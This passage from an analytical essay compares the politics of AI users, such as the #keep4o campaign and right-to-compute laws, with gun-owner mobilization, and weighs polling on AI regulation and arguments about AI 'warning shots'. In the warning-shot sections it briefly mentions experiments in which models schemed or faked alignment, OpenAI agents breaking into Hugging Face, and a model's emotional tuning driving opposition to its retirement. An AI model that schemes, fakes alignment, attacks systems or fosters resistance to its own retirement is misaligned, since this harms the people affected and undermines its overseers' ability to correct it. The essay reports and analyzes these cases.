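Many of the vapers' groups existed before Trump proposed his ban, whereas TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, tried to mobilize its users in a single day. On March 5, 2024, House members introduced a bill that would force TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app within 165 days or lose access to the American market. Two days later TikTok showed users a message urging them to call Congress and "stop a TikTok shutdown". According to Fortune (2024), the message warned that the government was about to take away the "Constitutional right to free expression" of 170 million Americans.

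So many people called that some offices shut off their phones. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50–0 that afternoon. Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024) presents the vote as a sign of lawmakers' anger.

The number of calls may have been small compared with TikTok's audience. Semafor reports that some offices received as many as 50. If all 435 House offices had received that many, the total would have been 21,750, or about one call for every 7,800 American users. Offices that switched off their phones may have missed many more. Still, the calls were weak evidence of commitment because each took one tap, and congressional staff knew how TikTok had prompted them. Platformer's *A new TikTok ban gains steam* reports that some users couldn't dismiss the message without pressing the call button or restarting the app, though TikTok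 said they could close it. Uber, Facebook, Google and Netflix had also used their apps to recruit users as lobbyists.

Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails* describes staff who dismissed the callers as uninformed or pranksters. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the committee's Republican chair, said the campaign had, if anything, exposed TikTok's influence over its users. Supporters of the bill already feared that a Chinese-owned app could sway American politics, and the calls looked like an example of that. In May, the House China Select Committee (2024) published a letter asking the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to examine whether the messages had broken a children's privacy law. An AI company that used its chatbot to mobilize people after a disaster could easily provoke the same reaction, particularly if lawmakers were already worried about how chatbots persuade people.

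The House passed the bill 352 to 65 on March 13, eight days after it was introduced. TikTok then prompted users to call their senators, according to NTD's *TikTok Urges Users to Call Congress After House Passes Bill* (2024). President Biden signed a version of the bill in April, and the Supreme Court upheld it the following January. But Trump, who credited TikTok with helping him among young voters, repeatedly postponed enforcement after returning to office. TikTok's users may therefore have had more influence as voters than as callers, as the vapers did.

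### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. Many users valued its warm, informal style. OpenAI removed it on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but users protested and OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13 because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, and it did not reverse this decision.

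The number of people this share represents depends on the total number of users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, applied it to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people. With 800 million users, the figure the protesters used, it would be 800,000. The protesters also objected that most ChatGPT users had free accounts and could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, for example, those 800,000 people would be 2 percent of the 40 million who could choose it.

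A petition to keep GPT-4o had more than 21,000 signatures when OpenAI removed the model (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*). It had 23,930 by October, according to the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位 (2026, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*). Supporters were still proposing new ways to save the model that month, but the campaign has hardly grown. About 30 people held a vigil with several hundred paper cranes outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on February 28.

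*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts on X from the first protest. About 27 percent expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 percent described depending on it for work. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". A rival chatbot would not have replaced Rui for this user, whereas a gun owner who loses one rifle can often buy a similar one.

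Lai also tested whether losing a choice changed how people protested. Among posts that complained of losing a choice, 27.7 percent used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 percent of the others. Of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", 16 used it (51.6 percent). Expressions of grief or betrayal did not reliably increase in the same way. The pattern is roughly what threat mobilization would predict, but 31 posts is a small sample, and Lai treats the result as an association.

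In February, the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) said Lai had shown that a user who loses a choice is twice as likely to join the resistance. Lai's study can't show that, because it covered only posts with the hashtag #keep4o and had no sample of people who lost GPT-4o and said nothing.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag for longer, collecting 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. That is almost ten posts per account, so a fairly small group wrote a lot. Of the 27,560 posts that made a demand:

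| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| That OpenAI explain its decisions or take responsibility for them | 46% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop changes to the model's behavior, including safety mechanisms | 21% |
| Stop portraying users as addicted, delusional or fake | 13% |
| Preserve the model for the long term, for example by releasing it for download | 4% |

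A post could make more than one demand. The percentages are approximate because Wu used a smaller OpenAI model to sort the posts and has so far published only preliminary checks of a different part of the coding.

GPT-4o's users defended a product that other people blamed for deaths. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made the model flatter its users excessively. By February 2026 the company faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers the attachment itself a safety problem, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Many users reject this description and say GPT-4o helped them work or cope with a disability. Lai's evidence partly supports them, since some of the protest was about work.

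These protests differ from the gun case because the threat to the product came from a company rather than the government. After the company withdrew GPT-4o, the protesters asked the FTC and a Senate committee to investigate it, so they wanted more government involvement, at least in this dispute. They could turn against it if a legislature responded to a death by requiring chatbots to discourage emotional attachment. From September 2025, ChatGPT moved some sensitive conversations to a different model regardless of which one the user had chosen, and Wu's figures show how unpopular such interventions were. Users would probably resist rules of that kind more than rules about how companies test their models before release.

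### Claude's rise during the Pentagon dispute

Early in 2026, people rallied behind the AI company Anthropic in its dispute with the government. Anthropic had refused to remove safeguards against using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, it lost its Pentagon contract, and President Trump called it a "Radical Left AI company". OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

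Claude was the most downloaded app in the United States on Saturday, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), using data from the research firm Sensor Tower, reports that it led on iPhones on Saturday and on all phones by Monday. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775 percent. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) links the change to anger over OpenAI's contract. It also reports that by the end of the week, Anthropic said more than a million people were signing up for Claude each day.

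The timing suggests that the dispute caused much of the rise, but other events may have contributed. Claude ranked about 42nd among free iPhone apps in early February, according to KQ2, a local news site. Anthropic then ran a Super Bowl advertisement aimed at OpenAI, and updates to Claude drew attention on Wall Street. A ranking also doesn't show how many people downloaded an app or whether they kept using it.

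The surge in Claude downloads looks a little like the surge in gun sales after Sandy Hook, though downloads are free. The politics were also nearly the reverse. Gun buyers were reacting to possible restrictions on their product, while many of Claude's new users were supporting a company that wanted to keep restrictions on its own. The episode is evidence that people will take sides in a dispute between an AI company and the government, but not that they will side against safety rules. It could, however, have started to tie party loyalties to particular chatbots, since the president had called one of the companies left-wing.

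### A legal right to compute

Supporters of "right to compute" laws treat access to computing as an extension of rights people already have. *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, from the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank that favors the idea, reports that Montana passed the first such law in April 2025, with a unanimous vote in the state senate. In early 2026, Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina were considering their own bills, and some New Hampshire legislators also wanted to put the right in the state constitution.

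Montana's law requires new AI regulations to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest in public health or safety. American courts use a similar test, strict scrutiny, for laws that burden fundamental rights. If an attacker used an AI model to disable a hospital, and the state then banned people from running any large model on their own computers, the state could easily show a compelling interest in safety. It would have more trouble showing that the ban was narrowly tailored, because a court might think a rule covering only dangerous uses would be enough.

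Montana's law would give opponents of regulation an argument in court, but a much weaker one than gun owners have in the Second Amendment. An ordinary state law doesn't bind Congress, and a later legislature can usually amend or repeal it. Montana's law also requires a way to shut an AI system down and return control to humans, as well as an annual review of risks.

The campaign for these laws has come largely from policy groups such as the Mackinac Center and the Abundance Institute, which argue that the laws attract business. Nearly all the speakers at Ohio's four committee hearings supported the bill, and the testimony against it concerned the water that data centers use. But speakers at a hearing are a poor guide to how many voters care. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven bills on data centers in September 2026. CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities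 more control over facilities* cites a poll in which Americans opposed a new data center in their area by more than two to one, and many of those opponents presumably use AI.

### What gun owners have that these users lack

| | Attachment | Organization and money | Party loyalty | Can people stockpile it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun owners | Self-defense, sport and, for many, identity | The NRA and its rivals; NRA dues of $51.7 million in 2024 | Strongest among Republicans | Yes, for decades |
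| Vapers, 2019 | Nicotine, often in place of cigarettes | CASAA, shops, a PAC and a trade group that paid for polling | Included enough Trump voters to worry his campaign | Yes, but the liquid expires |
| TikTok users, 2024 | Entertainment, and income for some | The company's own message | Neither party defended them in committee | No |
| GPT-4o users, 2025–26 | A companion or a work partner | Volunteers with a hashtag and petitions | None visible | No, because OpenAI keeps the model |
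| Claude's new users, 2026 | Support for Anthropic's position | No organization of their own | Possibly against Trump | No |

The vapers most resembled the gun owners, and they had the most success. They had a standing organization and local shops where customers met, and some belonged to the president's own party and might not vote. GPT-4o's users may have been more attached to their product, but they had no officials to pressure. They could only cancel their subscriptions, which they threatened to do on February 13, and the company, which counts them as 0.1 percent of its users, can afford to lose them.

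The #keep4o protesters had no dues-funded organization like the NRA and had to build one themselves, mostly after losing the model. Their archive of more than 1,070 testimonials and their survey of 604 users took work that volunteers find hard to sustain. ChatGPT subscribers pay every month, but the money goes to OpenAI, which can spend it on its own priorities.

### Models that people can keep

Most people reach a chatbot through a company's computers, so they have nothing to hide or hoard if a law takes it away. Open-weight models are different, because the developer publishes the file of numbers, called weights, that makes the model work. Anyone can copy the file and run it without the developer's permission. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 35 gigabytes:

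70 billion × 0.5 bytes = 35 billion bytes

That fits on an ordinary laptop's drive, although running the model well takes more powerful hardware than most people own. The largest open models are many times bigger.

People who feared a ban could stockpile such models more easily than guns, because copies cost almost nothing and one person can supply thousands of others. This would make a later ban on possession very hard to enforce. The industry would not profit from a rush of downloads as gun makers do from a rush of buyers, although companies that sell the hardware might. Downloads would also be a poorer measure of fear than background checks, because nobody has to spend several hundred dollars to download a file.

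Owners of a downloaded model might react to a proposed ban much as gun owners do, because they would have something at home to lose. They would also have reason to fear a registry. The GPT-4o protesters sought this kind of ownership. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights organization asked OpenAI to release the model's weights, and OpenAI had not responded by October. Some users had already tried to imitate the model by training a new one on its answers. But the demand for the weights has never had broad support even within the movement. An earlier petition to release them had only 472 signatures.

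### Is using AI an identity?

Lacombe, Howat and Rothschild surveyed gun owners on how strongly they identified with other owners. Neither Lai nor Wu asked AI users a similar question. Both analyzed posts by people who had already joined a protest, so their results can't show how many AI users think of themselves as a group, or whether the ones who do are more opposed to regulation.

The posts do contain some of the elements that gun owners' identity grew from. The protesters call themselves a community and describe hostile outsiders, who are sometimes real. A member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote in November 2025 that he hoped GPT-4o "dies soon". In Wu's study, one in eight posts that made a demand objected to how other people portrayed GPT-4o's users, a complaint similar to the one gun owners make when columnists try to shame them.

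However, people can be attached to a chatbot without being attached to others who use chatbots. The user who mourned Rui was grieving for one companion. The slogan "We Vape, We Vote" refers to the people who use a product, while "#keep4o" refers to the product. For users to fight AI regulation together, they would need a shared identity that included people who use chatbots for homework, office work, programming and company, and who may have little else in common.

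To find out whether AI users would mobilize as gun owners do, researchers could adapt the gun-owner questions and interview the same AI users before and after a serious attempt to restrict a chatbot. They would need to ask how much being an AI user matters to people, and then check who contacts a legislator. The study would be most useful if it included people who run models on their own computers, because they have the most to lose from a ban.

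## What surveys and theorists say about the politics of an AI disaster

People who worry about advanced AI often discuss the possibility of a "warning shot", a harmful but survivable incident that alerts the public to a greater danger while there is still time to act. A warning shot resembles a focusing event such as a school shooting, but a school shooting is itself the harm that gun-control supporters want to prevent. An AI warning shot would have to convince people that something similar but much worse could happen, though it never has, and legislators would have to act on that prediction.

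### The case that a disaster would unite the public

Most of these arguments come from essays on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people discuss AI risk, and not from studies. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that people need a single event to make them confront where they are heading, and that such events change institutions as well as individuals. Its example is Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, when Americans assumed they led the world in science.

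Sputnik changed American institutions and led the government to spend far more on rockets and research. If an AI disaster left Americans feeling that a rival was ahead, the same response would mean building more powerful AI faster.

*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that small warning shots, including cyberattacks and experiments in which AI models schemed or pretended to share their developers' goals, have already influenced the debate. It also gives reasons to expect larger ones. AI progress may be slow or uneven, so systems could fail visibly before they can do irreversible damage. But it accepts that these reasons don't make a high-profile incident likely.

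*Warning shots* argues that people who predict inaction are comparing AI with the wrong disasters. In those cases, politicians could usually wait for a tragedy before acting, because their own lives were not at risk. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including them, so once they understood this they would treat it as seriously as a possible war. The essay suggests nuclear weapons as the closest comparison.

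Nuclear history gives this argument some support. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, although the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the 1980s. Getting politicians to believe that they are in danger is the harder part. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". It also reports an October 2026 poll in which 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction.

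Personal danger doesn't determine a politician's views either. Gabrielle Giffords campaigned for gun control after a gunman shot her, while Steve Scalise, a Republican congressman whom a gunman nearly killed in 2017, said the experience had strengthened his support for gun rights.

### The case that people would explain it away

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* assumes that building AI more intelligent than all humans would kill everyone, and warns against waiting for a disaster to prove it. It argues that an incident would lead to restraint only if it happened early enough, made a strong and sudden impression, and surprised people. People would also have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and someone would need to have a policy ready.

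An engineered pandemic would easily make a strong impression, but people might not blame AI for it. Scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began, and an engineered virus might show no sign that AI had helped design it. A chatbot company could search its records, but it might have kept only the conversations its safeguards flagged, which probably would not include those of an attacker who got past the safeguards. People might also conclude that they needed AI to develop vaccines. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths by the essay's count, and governments have still done little to prepare for another pandemic.

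Investigators could probably detect AI's part in a cyberattack more easily. The essay compares two attacks that predate AI agents. In 2021, criminals forced the operator of the Colonial Pipeline to stop pumping fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the attack caused panic buying and lines at gas stations. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and made little lasting impression outside the security community. The public therefore seems to respond to disruption it can feel.

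Even after an AI disaster, people might want more AI for defense. After Anthropic found hackers using Claude in a 2025 operation, it argued that the same abilities that helped the hackers made Claude crucial for stopping such attacks. Wayne LaPierre used similar logic when he proposed armed guards after Sandy Hook. Either approach might work, but both also give opponents of restrictions an alternative to support.

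The essay concedes that repeated, severe disruption could exhaust the public's patience with AI-powered defense. It leaves AI systems that act on their own for later research, though these might be easier to blame. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI itself identified them as the likely attackers.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* calls it callous to wish for a disaster that campaigners are supposed to be preventing. It also argues that an event works as a warning only for people who already have some idea of what it would mean. Social-movement researchers hold a similar view, that people need a convincing account of who is to blame. If the paper is right, campaigners would have to do much of the explaining before the disaster.

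### The comparison with gun control

Gun-rights writers have their own reasons to doubt AI regulation. Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* argues that the "logic" of gun control fails just as badly when applied to AI, as in proposals to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and to license advanced AI. It grants that such rules might work briefly, because a data center is about as hard to hide as a large illegal gun factory. But it doesn't expect them to work for long, and points to 3D printing, which has let people make guns at home.

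Gun-control supporters usually reply that a law some people can evade may still stop most others, and that reply applies here too. Rules on training the largest models would also cover only a few companies with enormous computing needs. The argument that people will evade the law is stronger against a ban on models they have already downloaded.

The article's argument is about enforcement. It doesn't predict that AI users will organize, but it does suggest how some of AI's defenders might harden their position after a disaster. Someone who already believes that gun laws burden the law-abiding and miss criminals can apply the same reasoning to an AI law, even if they have no attachment to a chatbot.

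### What Americans say about regulating AI

Polls in 2025 found little division between the parties over AI regulation. In a University of Maryland survey, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to support government certification of AI systems, according to RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025). Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) found in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that majorities of both parties wanted strict regulation. After they accounted for ideology, age, income and other characteristics, party made no significant difference. That test may understate the role of party, because ideology and party are closely linked.

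In 2026, Republican majorities still wanted rules, but most polls found a sizable gap between the parties. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) gives figures from May, before the attack on Hugging Face. Figures from the autumn come from three national polls and one in Georgia: Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), on an AP-NORC poll; CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, on a Reuters/Ipsos poll; *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Navigator Research, a progressive polling group; and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026).

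| Source | Date of poll | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eichen and colleagues | April 2025 | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% |
| RCR Wireless | July–August 2025 | Government should certify AI systems | 81% | 84% |
| Fox News | May 2026 | Rules should protect the public before promoting innovation | 83% | 77% |
| Labow | September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |
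| CNA | October 2026 | Support stricter government regulation | 80% | 61% |
| Navigator Research | October 2026 | Want more regulation | 74% | 61% |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | October 2026, Georgia only | Government should do more, instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves | 82% | 61% |

The wording varies too much for the table to show a trend. But most Republicans chose the more cautious answer every time, and the widest gap between the parties is 22 points. Gallup's recent polls on gun laws have usually found a gap of around 50 points, with most Republicans not wanting stricter laws.

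AI users want more regulation almost as often as everyone else. Navigator Research found that 66 percent of Americans wanted more, including 62 percent of frequent users and 57 percent of people who said they loved the technology. If frequent users were about half the sample, the other half would have to average 70 percent:

(66 − 0.5 × 62) ÷ 0.5 = 70

That would be a gap of eight points, whereas gun owners are far less likely than other Americans to want stricter gun laws. AI use and worry about AI have also grown together. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 survey, 48 percent of voters used AI at least monthly, up six points since June, and 63 percent were extremely or very worried about it, up seven points in two years. One Republican who spoke to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution jokingly calls ChatGPT her boyfriend, but wants both the government and the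 companies held accountable.

These answers may not predict how users would react to a particular law. "More regulation" could mean labels on fake videos, which would not burden most users, or limits on how warmly a chatbot may talk to them. In the gun debate, support for a general idea has coexisted with strong resistance to a bill.

### Before and after the summer of 2026

The incidents of 2026 seem to have made AI more important to Americans more than they changed people's minds about it. In December 2025, 7 percent of Americans placed AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to address. Navigator Research put the share at 11 percent in August, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. Support for more regulation rose by only six points between December and October.

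In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62 percent of voters thought that AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk, about the same as in August 2025. The share of Americans who thought that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August 2026 to 39 percent in September, the highest since polling on the question began in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about as large, the margin of error for the change is nearly four points, so the rise could be chance.

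Many people had made up their minds before July. In Fox News' May poll, 77 percent of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, which left little room for that share to rise. This fits the theory of warning shots, since people have less reason to change their beliefs after an event they expected.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute the rise in AI's priority to the attack on Hugging Face alone. AI gained four points in the eight months to August and ten in the next two. By then the election was near, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning, and Dario Amodei had called for companies to pace their progress. The Straits Times reports that 69 percent of Americans had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. These warnings may have drawn as much attention as the attack.

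Levels of fear depend heavily on how pollsters ask, so politicians who want to act and those who don't can each cite a recent poll. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent of Americans concerned about a threat to human survival. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. In an October poll reported by The Pulse of NH, only 33 percent saw a "high risk" of extinction.

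### Experiments

A poll taken after an incident can't separate the incident's effect from that of everything else in the news, but an experiment could, by randomly choosing which participants read about an incident, as Menon and colleagues did with a fictional mass shooting. Few such experiments on AI seem to have been published.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a related experiment in which participants chose between pairs of proposed AI regulations. The proposals differed in purpose (safety or innovation), developer (governments or technology firms), and scope (national or international). For example, if participants picked government proposals 56 percent of the time and firms' proposals 44 percent, and the other features varied at random, the 12-point difference would come from who developed the rules.

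This design varies the rules but not the events that lead to them. Researchers could test the effect of a disaster by showing a random half of the participants a news report about an AI system that killed people. The survey already asks how much people expect AI to affect them, and whether for better or worse, so the researchers could also check whether people who expect to benefit react differently to the report.

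### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

A Republican legislator who votes for a stricter gun law risks losing a primary, but if he voted to regulate AI, he would be voting with most Republicans. Eichen and colleagues cite the Senate's 99-to-1 vote in the summer of 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's tax bill. Seventeen Republican governors had opposed the moratorium. But the vote didn't require senators to agree on any rule, and many conservatives prefer to leave regulation to the states.

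Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) is the clearest sign that this agreement may weaken, because Pew has asked the same question every year since 2021. In 2023, 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life. By June 2026, the figures were 49 percent for Republicans and 56 percent for Democrats. The attack on Hugging Face came after the survey, so it can't have caused the reversal.

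Concern about AI in daily life rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but barely changed among moderates in both parties. The drop matters for legislation because conservative Republicans are the voters Republican legislators most need in primaries. Some prominent conservatives still want federal action, including Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump. People who are less concerned about AI in daily life also don't necessarily oppose regulating it.

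Competition with China may also be dividing the parties. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competing with countries like China highly important. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of Americans said that developing AI safely mattered more than staying ahead of the world, and 23 percent said the opposite. But when Politico's pollsters asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind, respondents were split, and Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead. Threat mobilization could explain the difference, since the Politico question asked people to accept a loss. After a disaster, opponents of a strict law could therefore argue that it would hand the lead in AI to China, which could persuade even voters who don't care about their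 chatbots.

Neither party clearly leads on the issue yet. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published on September 22, two days before the AP-NORC poll began, gave Democrats a significant advantage among voters. The two polls may differ because one surveyed all adults and the other only voters, or because of how the questions were asked.

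Data centers have become more partisan than AI regulation. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans supported limits on building them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. A Republican who resists AI regulation may therefore lose few votes in a general election, as is often true of Republicans who oppose popular gun laws.

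Some of that opposition is going into local decisions instead of national politics. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that voters approved most of the ballot measures restricting data centers, 21 of them in Ohio. Cato thinks local communities should make these choices, but worries that Senator Bernie Sanders and others are using the results to argue for a national ban. If Democrats demanded a national ban, Republicans who had voted against a data center in their own town might still oppose the ban.
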